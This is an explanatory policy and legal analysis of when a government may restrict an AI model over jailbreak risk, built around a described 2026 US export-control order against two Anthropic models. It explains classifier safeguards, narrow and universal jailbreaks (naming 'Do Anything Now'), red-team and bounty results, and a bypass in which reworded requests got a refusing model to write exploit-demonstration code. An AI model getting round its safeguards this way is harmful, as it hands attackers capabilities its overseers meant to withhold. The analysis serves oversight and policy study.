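# When a government can restrict an AI model over jailbreak or weaponisation risk, and what evidence it needs

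## What a jailbreak is and what a government would have to show

The most capable AI models mostly run on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. A user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, but never holds a copy of the model. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's numerical parameters and run it. Hosting lets a developer put checks between the public and the model and tighten them after release. These checks, together with the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, are its safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets it to do what the safeguards should block.

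Governments care about jailbreaks because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for a thief. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic after officials heard of a jailbreak. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the US had never before used such powers against an AI model. Whether a jailbreak can justify such controls depends on what the model's safeguards do and how much else has to happen before the jailbreak causes damage.

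### Safeguards and the safety margin

Anthropic's models are a useful example because the company has described their safeguards in detail, though it has an interest in making those safeguards look strong. It lists four layers: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

Safety training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests, but it is weak on its own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model with no other protection, and 4.4% succeeded after classifiers were added. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they score as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the public model released in September 2026, describes two stages of screening. A detector that needs little compute screens all traffic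 by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. It passes anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a larger classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, a blocked request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

Access controls determine who can use which version of a model. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing security or biomedical work must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Monitoring means that staff search past traffic for patterns of misuse. VKTR reported that Anthropic keeps all traffic from models of this class for 30 days.

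A classifier in effect gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the system blocks it. No cut-off cleanly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so a stricter cut-off stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more ordinary work. The problem is especially bad in cybersecurity, where a request to search a program for vulnerabilities may come from the program's owner or from someone planning to break in.

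Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers strict. It sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), low-risk dual uses such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and benign uses such as debugging. It designed the classifiers to block the prohibited and high-risk groups entirely. They also block a large share of the low-risk group and, by accident, some of the benign group. These blocked but probably harmless requests are the safety margin, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as much larger than in any earlier launch.

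Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system handed the question to the weaker model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says such handoffs happen in under 5% of sessions on average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in testing. That system covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the units differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they give some idea of how broad Anthropic's safeguards were in June.

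A prompt that gets past the classifier may produce only material in the margin, which the developer would have allowed in a less cautious product. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. The wider the margin, the more minor jailbreaks testers can find, so a raw count of reported jailbreaks is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

### Why some jailbreaks will always exist

A model learns from examples which requests to refuse. According to CNAS, training approximates a boundary between what to answer and what to refuse, and better data makes the approximation more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly to requests unlike those it has seen. Attackers look for the places where the boundary is wrong. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and independent evidence supports this view. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing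 body, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found jailbreaks that work across a range of harmful request categories in every system it had tested. It also found that experts needed more and more time to discover them for certain models and categories.

How long it takes to find a jailbreak depends heavily on who is trying. Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack several versions of their classifiers. Against one version, no paid tester found a single technique that drew out detailed answers to all eight target questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Against the final version, more than 1,700 hours of attempts produced no such technique. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that a public bounty on Fable 5 turned up two jailbreaks, each specific to one task, in about 100,000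 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours. Yet according to CNAS's account of Anthropic's documentation, UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. A bounty that finds no jailbreak is useful evidence, but a government cannot infer from it what a skilled and well-equipped team could do.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak, such as either of the two found through the Fable 5 bounty, works for one or a few specific requests. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests. The best-known case is "Do Anything Now", a block of text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any question, whether about hacking, weapons or prohibited sexual content, to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give.

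However, the word "universal" has no settled meaning. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to a technique that consistently gets past safeguards on most of the target questions in one domain. CNAS applies it to a technique that works on many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. A technique that consistently unlocked most questions about biological weapons, and nothing else, would be universal by Cunningham's definition but perhaps not by CNAS's. Officials who use the word in a finding need to state the range of requests they tested.

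People also disagree about whether a given trick is a jailbreak. When a researcher published one against Fable 5, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it only got the model past its conversational refusals. The company said a true jailbreak would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. This definition requires danger, which suits a developer because fewer bypasses count as jailbreaks. It seems cleaner to call any successful bypass a jailbreak and assess separately how much it matters.

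### Misuse potential, weaponisation risk and demonstrated harm

Misuse potential is what a model could help an attacker do, as shown by tests or argument. In one test in Anthropic's September system card, Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. The result clearly shows the ability, but nobody was in danger, because the test environment lacked some of the browser's usual defences and Firefox's makers had already fixed the flaws in a later version.

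Weaponisation risk is the risk that people will use such an ability to build or carry out an attack. For instance, a criminal gang might get a model to write ransomware and then use it against a hospital. The risk depends on the gang and the hospital as well as on the model. Demonstrated harm is damage that has occurred and that someone can trace to the model. In this example, there would be demonstrated harm if the ransomware had locked the hospital's patient records and investigators had found that the model wrote it.

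Developers usually measure misuse potential with safeguards off, to find the worst case, but the public uses the model with safeguards on. Anthropic reports that, with safeguards on, Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because classifiers divert those requests to Opus 4.8. A serious jailbreak would close the gap between what the public can get and what the underlying model can do. This is the reason to worry about jailbreaks, and a government would need to check whether a particular jailbreak does this.

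### From jailbreak to harm

For a jailbreak to justify a restriction, six things have to hold:

1. The bypass works.
2. It unlocks something dangerous.
3. Attackers could not easily get the same thing elsewhere.
4. Someone able and willing to attack obtains it.
5. Harm follows.
6. The restriction would prevent that harm.

Each condition presupposes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that officials are certain the bypass works and give each remaining condition a 50% chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that the restriction prevents a harm is then about 3%. That might be more than enough to justify the restriction if the harm is an epidemic, but far too low if it is a defaced website.

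A jailbreak report typically consists of a prompt and the model's reply. If someone else can reproduce the result, the report proves that the bypass works, but not any of the other five things a government would have to show.

An expert needs to assess the reply, even if it looks like proof of danger. It may lie within the safety margin. It may also be poor, because bypassing safeguards often damages a model's performance. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one bypass method and to 49% under another. They concluded from this difference that attackers could probably find methods that reduce performance less.

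Testing of Fable 5.1 shows that a reported break may not hold up under review, and that review can still leave questions open. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted security work and that the other ten consisted of individually harmless requests, which its policy also allows. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, but four did, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, but this is an expectation, not a measured result. Those four sessions deserve more attention than the word "permitted" suggests, because a victim would suffer much the same harm whichever model wrote which part.

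The same model output can become less useful to attackers over time as they become able to get it elsewhere. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, and nothing else could have, it would have helped attackers a great deal. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same answer would give them nothing.

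CNAS distinguishes a jailbreak that only one sophisticated team can reproduce from a prompt that anyone can copy off the internet. If a trusted researcher reports a jailbreak and keeps it confidential, officials have little evidence that criminals have it, but some evidence that criminals could find it. That evidence is stronger if the researcher found it in only an afternoon. Even with a jailbreak, an attacker usually has to complete several steps. A narrow jailbreak may help with one step, but the model's classifiers or the target's own defences could still stop the attacker at the next.

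The last condition, that the restriction would prevent the harm, is easy to overlook. Attackers who lose access to one model may switch to another, while defenders lose a tool they were using to fix their software.

The evidence a government needs also depends largely on which restriction it wants to impose. It can order the developer to repair the safeguard, limit access to verified users or particular nationalities, require a licence before the developer supplies the model, order the model's withdrawal, or bar public agencies from buying it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further and allow for blocking the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Developers sometimes hold back models on their own initiative.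 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Acting too easily or too late

If any working jailbreak were enough to justify a ban, a government could ban any model it chose. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the institute tested remains open to some form of bypass. Such a rule would also do the most harm to developers that invite outsiders to attack their models and publish the results, because officials would hear about their jailbreaks, and this would lead other developers to test less.

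Waiting for demonstrated harm is no better, because nobody can recall a pathogen after its release and an attack on a power grid does its damage in hours. Legislatures are slow even when they agree, as Amodei argued in June 2026 when he compared political institutions to Tolkien's slow-speaking Treebeard. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he proposed mandatory testing for cyber, biological and other severe risks, with power for the government to block dangerous models. His proposal would give the government more control over Anthropic's own products, which lends his argument some credibility, though the same rules would bind its competitors.

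So a government has to act on evidence it can gather before an attack: what the bypass unlocks, what other tools already provide, and who is likely to get hold of the bypass. That evidence will nearly always show some remaining risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that developers can never reduce the risk to precisely zero. A government that insisted on zero would therefore have to ban every model.

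## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted both models, and on 30 June it withdrew the restriction. Reporters saw the department's three letters to the company, and Anthropic published its own account. Much of the other information about the order comes from unnamed people on one side or the other.

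### Before the release

Anthropic had been sharing an earlier Mythos model since April through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations search their own software for flaws before attackers do. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government approved 111 organisations for access, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, and the company denied any such ties.

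Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked, but the episode reduced trust in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given a US business, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

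On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* that it gave officials no way to stop a release.

### What Amazon found and whom it told

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic says they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the research at Anthropic's invitation. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. By her account,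 they did not show Fable 5 finding unknown flaws in software that people use.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House on Thursday 11 June. Accounts differ on how he came to raise it. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said Amazon was responding to a request from the administration for feedback. If so, officials were already asking about the model's weaknesses, which would fit the NSA's earlier pressure.

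Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios does not name the companies or describe what they told officials, so it is unclear whether they had independent findings, which would strengthen the government's case considerably.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to its models through Amazon's cloud business. This makes the research more credible, because an investor has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in a product it profits from. Amazon may not have wanted a shutdown, however. Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

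### The letter and the shutdown

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met to discuss the model. The administration then demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Amodei joined three calls with senior officials. He defended the safeguards and argued that this bypass was too specific to carry the risks of a broader jailbreak, but he did not persuade them. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

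Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21pm Eastern time. Such a letter privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

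Bloomberg's reporters found nothing in the letter to show why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' reporters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), found that Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named this danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic says it received no specific details of the concern.

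The order still allowed Americans to use both models. But under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore have needed a licence, just as a customer in Toronto would. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10pm the company had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

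Anthropic removed the models completely after officials had spent the afternoon asking for a withdrawal. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, writes that Anthropic "chose" to do this, which is true only in a narrow sense, because the alternative was to keep serving an unknown number of foreigners and risk prosecution.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about much of what happened before the letter arrived. The main conflicting accounts come from unnamed sources, except for statements by a company spokesperson. Some of these accounts appear in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), which describes how relations between the two sides broke down.

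| Point in dispute | Government side | Anthropic's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The launch | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway (Axios) | The government explicitly approved the release (Axios) |
| The warning | Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get the model withdrawn (Axios) | The government called at 1pm, set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat (Axios) |
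| Reaching Amodei | Anthropic said he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat (Cai and Haslett) | The retreat story is "absolutely false", and he was on the phone within 75 minutes (Cai and Haslett) |
| The response | Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real (Axios) | Anthropic did not refuse to resolve the issue (Axios) |

The two accounts of the launch are compatible, because Anthropic said when it released Fable 5 that some jailbreaks would exist, and officials could have approved the model knowing this. A Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times adds some support for Anthropic's version. In it, people close to the matter said agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch.

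The accounts of the warning also overlap, since more than four hours passed between 1pm and the letter. Even by the government's account, Anthropic had less than a day. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this kind of problem would take weeks. If they were right, Anthropic could only have met a 90-minute deadline to fix or withdraw the model by withdrawing it.

The disagreement over Anthropic's response is harder to resolve. Both sides accept that Amodei argued the bypass was not serious and that Anthropic did not withdraw the models before the letter came. Outsiders would need a record of the calls to determine whether he also rejected a later fix, or a temporary pause while engineers worked on one.

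### The government's case

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, gave the administration's fullest public defence in a post on X on 13 June. According to Albergotti's report, Sacks said the government had received a warning that Fable 5 could be jailbroken and had told Anthropic. He said that Amodei replied that the jailbreak was not a serious risk and refused to fix it, and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

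Anthropic's own statements about the models are the best argument for this position. The company had held back Mythos from general release because of its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only its safeguards keep them from users, so an official who hears of a way through those safeguards two days after launch has good reason to worry. The official would also naturally expect the company that issued the warnings to treat the report as urgent.

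An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently from its competitors because their models did not surpass the level set by Mythos and so were not national security threats. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first harden its own systems.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A developer's response affects risk, because a flaw that engineers are already repairing will probably be open for less time, but a dismissive reply does not make the flaw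 itself more dangerous.

Officials never publicly showed that this bypass gave access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. They told Anthropic that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, but the public descriptions of Amazon's research come from Anthropic and from an expert Anthropic chose. The government may have had classified reasons for disagreeing with both. Without seeing any such reasons, outsiders can accept that officials were right to investigate and still doubt that they had enough evidence to justify a shutdown.

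### Anthropic's reply

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over a narrow jailbreak like this one, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

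Anthropic knew more about the research than the phrase "verbal evidence" might suggest. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and Amazon had told it about the findings before speaking to the government. But the government had not told Anthropic in writing what officials had concluded and why. The lack of a written explanation is a serious complaint, because a company cannot rebut an assessment it has not seen.

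Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. It did not mention that Fable 5 had written code demonstrating an exploit, so a reader would have thought the model had only pointed out flaws. Anthropic disclosed the code on 30 June and said that every other model it had tested could write the same demonstration. If correct, that claim greatly reduces the importance of the finding. But a government deciding how much to rely on a developer's account should notice such omissions, even where the developer's overall conclusion may be sound.

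The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

### Moussouris's assessment

Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and spent years helping to renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, after its rules on "intrusion software" inadvertently covered defensive work. After reading the Amazon paper, she wrote on X, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *It's not a jailbreak*). In her view, the researchers had asked for things that people defending software need every day: finding a flaw, fixing it and testing that the fix works.

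Yet by Moussouris's own account, Fable 5 refused the researchers' direct request and then did closely related work when they reworded it. That is a bypass, and Anthropic called it one. Her argument is therefore more persuasive as a judgement about severity, namely that the bypass only got the model to do ordinary security work.

Anthropic describes the code from the exercise as a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris describes it as scripts that test a patch, which the researchers produced through several manual steps. Both descriptions may well fit the same code. Testers often check a patch by trying to trigger the original flaw, and code that triggers the flaw is useful to an attacker if the target has not installed the patch. So a request made for defensive reasons can still produce something harmful, although blocking it also hinders defensive work.

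Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model less useful to defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix but right about its effect on defenders, since Anthropic says its repaired classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but she acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models, but it adds little to what is known about the jailbreak.

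### Was the jailbreak the real reason?

The earlier disputes made some people suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, cited the administration's hostility to the company and questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were driving the decision, CyberScoop reported. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, and a White House official told Axios the two were completely unrelated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth undercut those denials by posting that events kept proving his department right to have expelled Anthropic.

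The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that the order against Anthropic was not only a grudge. On 26 June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. Officials were evidently worried about powerful models from more than one company, though they sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic a legal order.

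A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House also acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If the suspicion did influence the decision, officials should have told Anthropic, which had no chance to answer it and could not have resolved it by repairing Fable 5's safeguards.

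### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a less active role. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this helped reduce friction.

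In a new letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

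Fable 5 remained restricted, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the underlying model. They let a known group of companies use Mythos 5 but made the public wait for a repair to Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly: Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Besides repairing the classifier, the company published four commitments:

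1. It will give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release.
2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share the new safeguards it builds in response. Officials will also see its threat-intelligence reports before publication.
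3. It will set up teams for joint research on government priorities and provide computing capacity for government testing.
4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so the government did not win everything on the list through the order. The company also promised 24-hour monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

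Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's undertakings to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company therefore had a strong reason to keep even the promises it described as voluntary.

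Lutnick posted on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the June executive order had made such reviews voluntary. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The repaired classifier is the obvious explanation, but the government may have cared as much about early access to future models.

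### What officials later said about the evidence

In July, Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls and had joined some of the calls on 12 June. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model's dissemination. There had been no interagency review, and he said the rules for is-informed letters did not require one.

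When committee members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment took place elsewhere in the department and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is the only source here for CAISI's view, and the researchers may have tested the original safeguards after the order. They may also have thought very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable. Publishing the evaluation, or a summary without sensitive details, would help outsiders tell which explanation is right.

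On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk was, which technical evaluations supported it, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had an opportunity to fix the problem. On 3 August, five Democratic senators complained in a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that officials had originally acted on an "undisclosed" concern and had negotiated the settlement out of public view. They asked the administration to explain how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and repairable flaws from capabilities that create an unacceptable risk.

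## Choosing the legal power and reading its test

Congress has never passed a law setting out when the government may withdraw an AI model because of a jailbreak. Officials who want to act at once therefore have to use a power that exists for another purpose, and its wording determines what they must prove. Evidence that satisfies one power's test may be almost irrelevant to another's. The table compares four powers, the first two of which Lutnick cited in his June letter.

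| Power | Who decides | Finding required | What a working jailbreak adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), emerging technologies | The Commerce Secretary, after an interagency process | The technology is essential to US national security | Little, because the test concerns the technology and not its safeguards |
| 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), military intelligence | Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security | An unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will get the item | Evidence of what a foreign unit could do with access, but not of who has it |
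| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the NSA | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Probably nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | For mitigation measures, a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | Support for the concern, if an official evaluation confirms it |

### The two provisions in the June letter

An is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement, but the government still needs a legal ground for that requirement. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They usually concern particular Chinese buyers that may be involved in weapons programmes, and they often come before public restrictions. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a letter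 takes effect immediately, without the public comment that a new rule would need.

The June letter used this tool much more broadly. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to any foreign person in the United States. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter changing or cancelling it.

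The first provision Lutnick cited, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has the President lead an interagency process to identify emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". The process must include a public comment period and consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well they would limit its spread abroad. The Commerce Secretary then controls the export of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and may use interim measures such as telling a company that it needs a licence.

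These questions make sense for a jailbroken model, because a restriction will achieve little if foreign developers already offer the same abilities or if controls would not stop the abilities from spreading. But nobody seems to have followed the process for Fable 5. S&P Global reported that Kessler told Congress the order needed no interagency review. That is hard to reconcile with section 4817, unless an earlier review had already identified models of this kind.

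The statute's wording attaches interim controls to technology that the process has already identified. Commerce could argue that Congress allowed these controls so that officials could act before a slow process ended. That argument has some force, since a comment period would give a foreign buyer time to obtain the technology, but the wording counts against it. The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick in June asked on what basis he could bypass the process. The letter from Representative Liccardo's office cites the wrong paragraph for the comment requirement, which is in subsection (a)(2)(C).

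Kessler's answer works better for Lutnick's second provision, which does not mention interagency review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) introduced Commerce's controls on military-intelligence users in January 2021. The current text, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, lets the bureau require a licence for specific exports if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go, directly or by diversion, to a military-intelligence purpose (an "end use") or organisation (an "end user"). The 

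controls cover Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries on two further restricted lists.

The regulation defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly. It means work such as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other listed military items in support of a military-intelligence body. Using Fable 5 to look for flaws in a bank's software would probably not qualify. A military-intelligence end user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services, such as Russia's GRU or North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. If the GRU itself were likely to use the model, the wording seems to cover any use, whatever its purpose.

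So this test is mainly about who will get the model, and Amazon's research had no bearing on that. The research might show what a GRU officer with an account could extract from Fable 5, but officials would also need some reason to expect that such officers had accounts or could easily open them. The suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos would be much more relevant, if it was true and the group had ties to military intelligence. Anthropic says officials never raised that concern with it.

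Even conclusive proof that Fable 5 would write ransomware for anyone who asked would not satisfy section 744.22, because a criminal gang is not a military-intelligence organisation. A government that wants to restrict the model because criminals could use it needs a different legal power.

The regulation does not define "unacceptable risk", so officials have a lot of discretion over how likely the diversion must be and how bad its effects, but less over the scope of the restriction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Commerce restricted every foreign national under a rule about certain countries' military intelligence. The best defence of the wider order is that spies use false names, so they could easily have evaded a ban on Russian and Chinese users. However, they could also have posed as Americans, whose access the order left in place. Anthropic closed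 that gap only by switching the models off for everyone.

Choosing section 744.22 also made the restriction harsher than the word "licence" suggests, because the bureau reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial. A Toronto hospital that wanted Fable 5 would probably have been refused. The letter of 26 June that Axios saw used similar language about diversion but applied it to a known list of organisations, which is a more natural use of the test than the original worldwide ban.

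### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers, so a government can use them against a jailbreak only if Anthropic exports something when Fable 5 answers a question.

*15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export as, among other things, sending an item out of the country or "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is called a deemed export. The deemed export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but expressly excludes object code, the version that computers run. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, someone releases technology or source code by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals it, or by exchanging it with them in speech or writing.

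Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might claim Anthropic was exporting: the model's weights (its numerical parameters), access to the running model, and its answers.

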